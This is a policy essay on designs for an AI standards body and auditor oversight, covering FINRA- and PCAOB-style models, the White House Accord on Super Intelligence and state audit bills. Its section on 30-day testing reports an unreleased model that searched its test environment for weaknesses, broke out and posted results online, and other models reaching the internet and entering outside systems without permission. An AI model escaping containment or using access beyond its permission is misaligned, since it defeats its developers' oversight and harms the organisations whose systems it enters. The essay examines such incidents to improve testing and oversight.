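The most detailed design comes from Mark Thomas, a recent graduate of Harvard Law School. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposed in April that Congress give legal powers to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates risk management and included every major developer except xAI. Each member would have had a board seat and paid fees. By July, in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), he had revised both features in ways that would make the body more independent. Members would elect a limited number of governors from industry, and independent governors would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. A levy on companies that sell compute would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could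 then threaten the budget, and people who run foreign models on American servers would contribute too.

Thomas expects to pay engineers about $1 million a year each. At that rate, 200 engineers would cost $200 million a year, about twice the budget of the chemical weapons inspectorate. But the levy could be small. If customers spent $200 billion a year on compute in the United States, a figure chosen only for illustration, a charge of 0.1 per cent would cover those salaries. Test hardware would cost extra.

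Thomas's method of choosing independent governors is less convincing. A candidate would need a majority of both the industry governors and the sitting independents, because he wants people whom the industry respects. On a board of nine independent and seven industry governors, four industry votes could block a candidate with a reputation for strictness.

Under Thomas's proposal, large rule changes would go through public comment and need a government supervisor's approval within months. Updates to benchmarks could take effect at once, and the supervisor could suspend them afterwards. FINRA already makes minor changes this way, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. If the private body failed to write a rule that the supervisor had requested, the supervisor could impose its own. The supervisor would also decide which companies count as frontier developers, since existing members could otherwise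 write the definition to suit themselves. Hassabis would leave that decision to the standards body.

Dario Amodei's proposed federal agency would not need a separate supervisor, and it could block a dangerous model from its first day instead of waiting for a voluntary scheme to prove itself. The main argument against it is that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas thinks the best remaining protection is a private board that only its own members can remove. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control.

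| | Hassabis | Google | Thomas | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above benchmark thresholds | Developers of frontier models, at first above 10^26 operations | Anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10^26 operations | Companies above financial thresholds |
| Funding | Mostly industry | Industry | Levy on compute providers | Presumably Congress |
| Board | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Independent and industry directors | Independent majority | None |
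| Supervisor | The federal government, agency not named | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among others | A new agency within Commerce | Not needed |
| Power over a release | None at first; later a compulsory pass | Developer attests that it followed its framework | Compulsory pass; suspension and fines | Government can block or reverse it |

Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency industry funding, expert committees and exemptions from civil service pay rules. He doubts that it would, because it has never combined all these features in a direct regulator. Some American bank regulators have part of the combination. They are funded by fees from banks and pay more than most of the civil service, though their salaries are nowhere near $1 million a year.

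### From the Bessent plan to the White House Accord

In July 2026 the government seemed close to adopting the FINRA model. Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan had reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, but not yet Trump. In the previous weeks, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and obtained significant changes to an OpenAI model before its release, and developers wanted something more predictable than such restrictions.

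The idea of an American standards body for AI drew unusually broad support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Hassabis's similar proposal, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and even David Sacks thought it better than direct federal regulation. But the Bessent plan did not specify which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for them or what the SEC would do. The SEC knows how to supervise private regulators, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

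The plan then lost momentum. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that officials met the leading AI companies at the White House in early August and that the government kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers. Officials also circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

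On 15 September, OpenAI said it was developing a standards body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). The companies started work without the government, although *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted federal oversight. They modelled the body on FINRA, but without a statute they could copy only part of it. No law would require rivals to join, and no supervisor could correct the body if it favoured its founders.

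On 29 September the government settled for a voluntary agreement. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new official term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

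- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into computer systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord's original text set no dates. The following weekend, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and reports to Trump and Wiles (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). On 3 December, members of the administration's task force met the signatories and agreed a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to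 form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet, according to the White House, as quoted by The Standard.

The timetable is fast, with the last deadline 124 days after the signing. At the recent pace, the leading model would change about two and a half times in that period. The order of the deadlines is odd, however, because the auditor is due a month before the standards for the controls it will examine. Companies may well ask their new auditors to help write those standards, and the auditors would then be checking their own work.

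### What a voluntary accord can do

The Accord creates no standards body or supervisor and sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly and work out common standards, so the planned Standards Authority might grow out of these meetings, but the Accord does not require it.

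The voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 give some idea of what to expect. They covered safety testing, security and the detection of AI-generated content. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop, in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, asked 16 signatories whether they would keep them. Only some said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. MIT Technology Review had found some progress on testing and cybersecurity, and less on public reporting, but nobody could tell how much of that progress the companies would have made anyway.

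Competition makes such promises hard to keep. This is Thomas's main reason for making membership compulsory, and he cites Anthropic, which gave up a safety guarantee for new models in early 2026 because it saw little sense in binding itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads a non-profit AI safety laboratory, accepts that a voluntary start may be practical. But according to Kahn, he wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, and he also wants independent audits of whether companies meet the body's standards. Hassabis says the tests must prove effective before the rules become compulsory, but he does not say who would decide whether they had.

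The Accord could still acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. In a negligence case, a lawyer could ask why a developer had no outside auditor when six of its rivals had promised to hire one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might also pursue a company that advertised safeguards it did not have. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC had opened an investigation of several AI companies by October. Both routes are slow and begin after something has gone wrong.

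### Incumbents, antitrust and foreign models

Critics of a FINRA for AI expect it to be lenient, and they can point to FINRA's own record. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says that "self-regulation is not viable". Thomas answers that capture threatens every kind of regulator, and that a public procedure for writing rules would be better than today's private lobbying. He also expects a body with perhaps a dozen members to be easier to watch than FINRA, which has more than 3,000. The members' conduct would be easier to watch, but a dozen very rich companies can also agree among themselves more easily than 3,000 brokers can. Thomas accepts that such a small membership concentrates power, and he proposes strong protection for whistleblowers and a supervisor willing to step in.

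A body could also be too strict with small developers. The head of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, called the plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a cartel. Thomas does not think the cost of compliance would protect large developers, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to train. He is probably right about fees, but delay could do more harm. A new company may have nothing else to sell while its model awaits approval, whereas Google has many other products. Exempting models below the frontier, as Hassabis proposes, would spare most small firms until they began to catch up.

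Antitrust law is a problem for a standards body because rivals that jointly decide when to release their products may be breaking the law, whatever their motive. In 1980, utilities' lawyers warned them on antitrust grounds against tying insurance to INPO membership. Hassabis's idea of a coordinated slowdown would be especially exposed to legal challenge. FINRA's members can agree on standards because Congress put the arrangement into a statute, and Thomas wants a similar exemption for AI safety. He suggests that, until Congress acts, the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement with some antitrust protection. The White House Accord cannot itself grant an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, has warned companies against using safety to lobby for rules that keep competitors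 out.

Another objection is that strict rules for American developers would achieve little if customers could switch to foreign models. Four days after the first reports of the Bessent plan, investors were still absorbing the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that rivals the best American ones. To keep customers from switching, Thomas would bar cloud companies and other businesses in the United States from offering a foreign model unless it met the same requirements. Foreign developers would have no vote on those requirements, partly because their staff could not get clearance for secret tests.

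Thomas proposes a public register for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. The government would test each model, and only registered ones would be legal to deploy. A business using one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. This could work reasonably well for banks and hospitals, which have lawyers and a reputation to lose. It would not stop a criminal from downloading the weights and running them at home, and Thomas acknowledges that no scheme can fully solve the problem. Kahn adds that no sales rule would reach a government that builds a dangerous model for its own military and never offers it to American customers.

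### What a 30-day test can find

Thirty days is enough for some useful tests. METR, the non-profit evaluator, needs one to two weeks for one of its standard evaluations, so a well-staffed body could run several at once and repeat any that gave strange results. It could test whether a model breaks into a test network or gives expert answers about dangerous viruses, but rare behaviour is much harder to catch.

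Suppose a model acting as an agent tries to escape its restrictions once in every 10,000 tasks. If testers run 3,000 tasks during the month, their chance of seeing at least one attempt is 1 − 0.9999^3,000, or about 26 per cent. They would need about 30,000 tasks to raise that chance to 95 per cent. After release, customers running a million tasks a day would encounter about 100 attempts in that day. The testers can improve their odds by choosing situations in which the model is more likely to misbehave, but they have to guess which situations those are.

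OpenAI ran into this problem in 2026 with an unreleased model that could work on long tasks. According to Kahn, the model received conflicting instructions about where to post an experiment's results. One instruction was to post them on a public website, which the model could not reach from its closed test environment. It spent an hour looking for weaknesses in that environment, broke out and posted the results. OpenAI said its existing evaluations had not captured such risks, and it paused deployment to develop new safeguards.

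The incident also shows that a review before release can come too late. Developers use their models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed comparable incidents. A test in the last 30 days before launch would not have prevented accidents during earlier tests. Thomas's design covers this gap better than Hassabis's, because even models used only by the developer's staff would have to pass the safety evaluations, and examiners would look at training as well as the finished product. The Accord's controls also apply during training.

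Developers keep changing their models after release, which shortens the useful life of any certificate. The Council on Foreign Relations article on the design of an AI regulator warns that one-time tests fail for such systems and that published results often omit their uncertainty. To keep the 30-day review current, a standards body would need to repeat parts of it after every major update, which would require more staff.

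### The government's own testers

Every design except a purely private one needs officials who understand the tests. The obvious source is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. Thomas would build his supervisor from it, and OpenAI also considers it the right foundation.

The administration replaced its first choice for director of CAISI, Collin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months and gave no reason. Arvind Raman became acting head while continuing to run the larger standards institute that CAISI belongs to. Kahn reports that some believed CAISI had lost influence as departments fought over who should lead on AI.

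The changes in CAISI's leadership suggest that a supervisor built around it could lose its leaders and political backing within months, though they don't prove that its engineers test models badly. The dismissal of Burns points to a more lasting problem, because most people who can test a frontier model have worked for a frontier developer. A government that rejects them for that reason will have few qualified candidates left. A waiting period or a ban on holding shares in the company would deal with the conflict of interest and exclude fewer qualified people.

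A body with good testers would also become a target for spies because, as the Council on Foreign Relations article notes, it would have access to unreleased models from every leading developer, which no single company has. It would have to spend more on security as its role in testing grew.

### Who chooses, pays and admits the auditors

Google and the signatories of the Accord would leave much of the checking to outside auditors, so the public would have to trust the auditors instead. A certificate authority such as DigiNotar could pass its audits and still be highly vulnerable to intruders. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could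 therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from formal qualifications, but she describes the Accord's omissions accurately.

Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and outside review of the auditors' work. AI audits also need two kinds of expertise that few firms combine. Accountants and security assessors know how to examine controls and evidence, while machine learning engineers know how a model might evade them. An American accountants' association and a company called AIUC have begun to offer a joint product that pairs a conventional audit of security controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. The combination is sensible, but Desai cautions that better methods cannot guarantee credible results.

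Developers would choose and pay their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest found among certificate authorities. The standards body could instead assign auditors and pay them from its levy. None of the four designs does this, although Thomas's would reduce the problem by having the body's own staff do the examinations. Desai would rely on disclosure and professional standards, which may be enough in a market with many clients. But with six signatories, losing one client could cost a specialised firm much of its income.

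Auditors' access to information matters at least as much. Google proposes giving them standard, predefined sets of documents, such as the technical summaries that developers publish with their models. Companies could fix problems before the auditor finished the report, and the final version would go to the FARO in confidence. There is a good reason for each provision, since a leaked report could reveal trade secrets or describe a weakness that had not been fixed. Together, however, the provisions would let an auditor establish whether a company had followed its procedures but not whether its model was dangerous, and the public would learn neither. At a minimum, the auditor should be able to request documents outside the standard set, question staff without a manager present and record problems that the company has since corrected.

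### The board that oversees accountants

Financial auditing had the same problems, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) now deals with them. Google lists the PCAOB among its models for a FARO, but the board is a closer model for an overseer of AI auditors.

Until 2002 American accountants largely policed themselves, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron had hidden large debts and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. A month later Deloitte published a favourable review of Andersen's quality controls. Few people trusted the system after that, and Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002.

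The law took 240 days, which is fast for Congress, and a second huge accounting fraud, at the telecoms company WorldCom, helped to push it through. American audit firms had to register with the new board by 22 October 2003, so the full response took 689 days. At the recent pace, the leading AI model would change about 14 times in that period.

The PCAOB writes auditing standards, which the SEC must approve. Its inspectors review a selection of finished audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. Each year they inspect every firm with more than 100 listed clients, and they inspect smaller firms at least every three years. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. The same Act forbids auditors to sell many other services to the companies they audit, which removes the conflict of interest that Enron's payments to Andersen had created.

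The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members, of whom exactly two must be or have been certified accountants, and audit firms do not vote on its rules, so it is not a self-regulatory organisation. Nearly all its money comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so audit firms cannot cut off its funding by withholding fees. Each listed company pays in proportion to its market value. The PCAOB makes careless audits riskier for the auditor, but a listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

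The PCAOB's inspectors still find many bad audits. They judged that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence in 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. They deliberately choose risky audits, so the rate across all audits is lower. The PCAOB has also had a scandal. Staff who left it for the accounting firm KPMG brought confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG used them to prepare. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The temptation to leak would be stronger at an AI equivalent, because a secret safety test loses most of its value once a developer has seen it.

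The PCAOB has little protection from the government, though it is well protected from auditors. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that had made its members hard to dismiss, and the SEC can now remove them at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. The plan failed in the Senate for procedural reasons, but the SEC pushed out the board's chair that summer and appointed a largely new board in early 2026. The board's 2026 budget is about $362 million, roughly 9 per cent less than the year before. That is still far more than most of the inspectorates that AI companies have cited as models receive. The levy that funds the board protects it from missed payments, but does not stop the SEC from reducing its work.

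The levy would need some adjustment to work for AI auditors. Thousands of listed companies share the cost of the PCAOB, but a charge on frontier developers would fall on a handful of firms, each with real influence over the total. Thomas's levy on compute would spread the cost more widely.

### State measures on AI auditors

In the version of California's SB 813 that Thomas discussed in April 2026, a state commission sets standards for private "independent verification organizations" and licenses them. A developer that passes their checks can gain some protection against lawsuits. Thomas objects that participation is voluntary and that AI companies have no direct part in writing the standards, which deprives the commission of their knowledge. But limiting the companies' role also makes it harder for them to capture the commission. A greater danger is that developers would shop around for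 the most lenient verifier, so the scheme would depend on the commission's willingness to withdraw licences.

The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before conducting audits that state law requires, and would let people report misconduct to that agency. It would also restrict auditors' ties to the companies they examine. The bill would answer part of Desai's complaint about the Accord. But a register mainly shows who the auditors are, and the PCAOB's experience suggests that someone also has to review finished audits to check their quality.

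Illinois's SB 315 would require large frontier developers to undergo outside audits. This would remove the main weakness of SB 813, which is that a careless developer can choose not to participate. It would also make the auditors' qualifications more important, since a company that wants only a certificate has every reason to hire the least demanding firm.

A federal law could override all three. Google wants the federal government to take the lead on frontier models because of their importance to national security, though it has also supported state laws on safety frameworks. In April Thomas argued that the industry could not get Congress to override state rules without votes from supporters of stricter safety, and that those supporters could not pass binding rules over the industry's opposition. He sees a supervised private body as the compromise. If Congress adopted it, it would do well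 to set the terms for auditors in the same law, because otherwise the companies' first audits under the Accord will become the standard by default.
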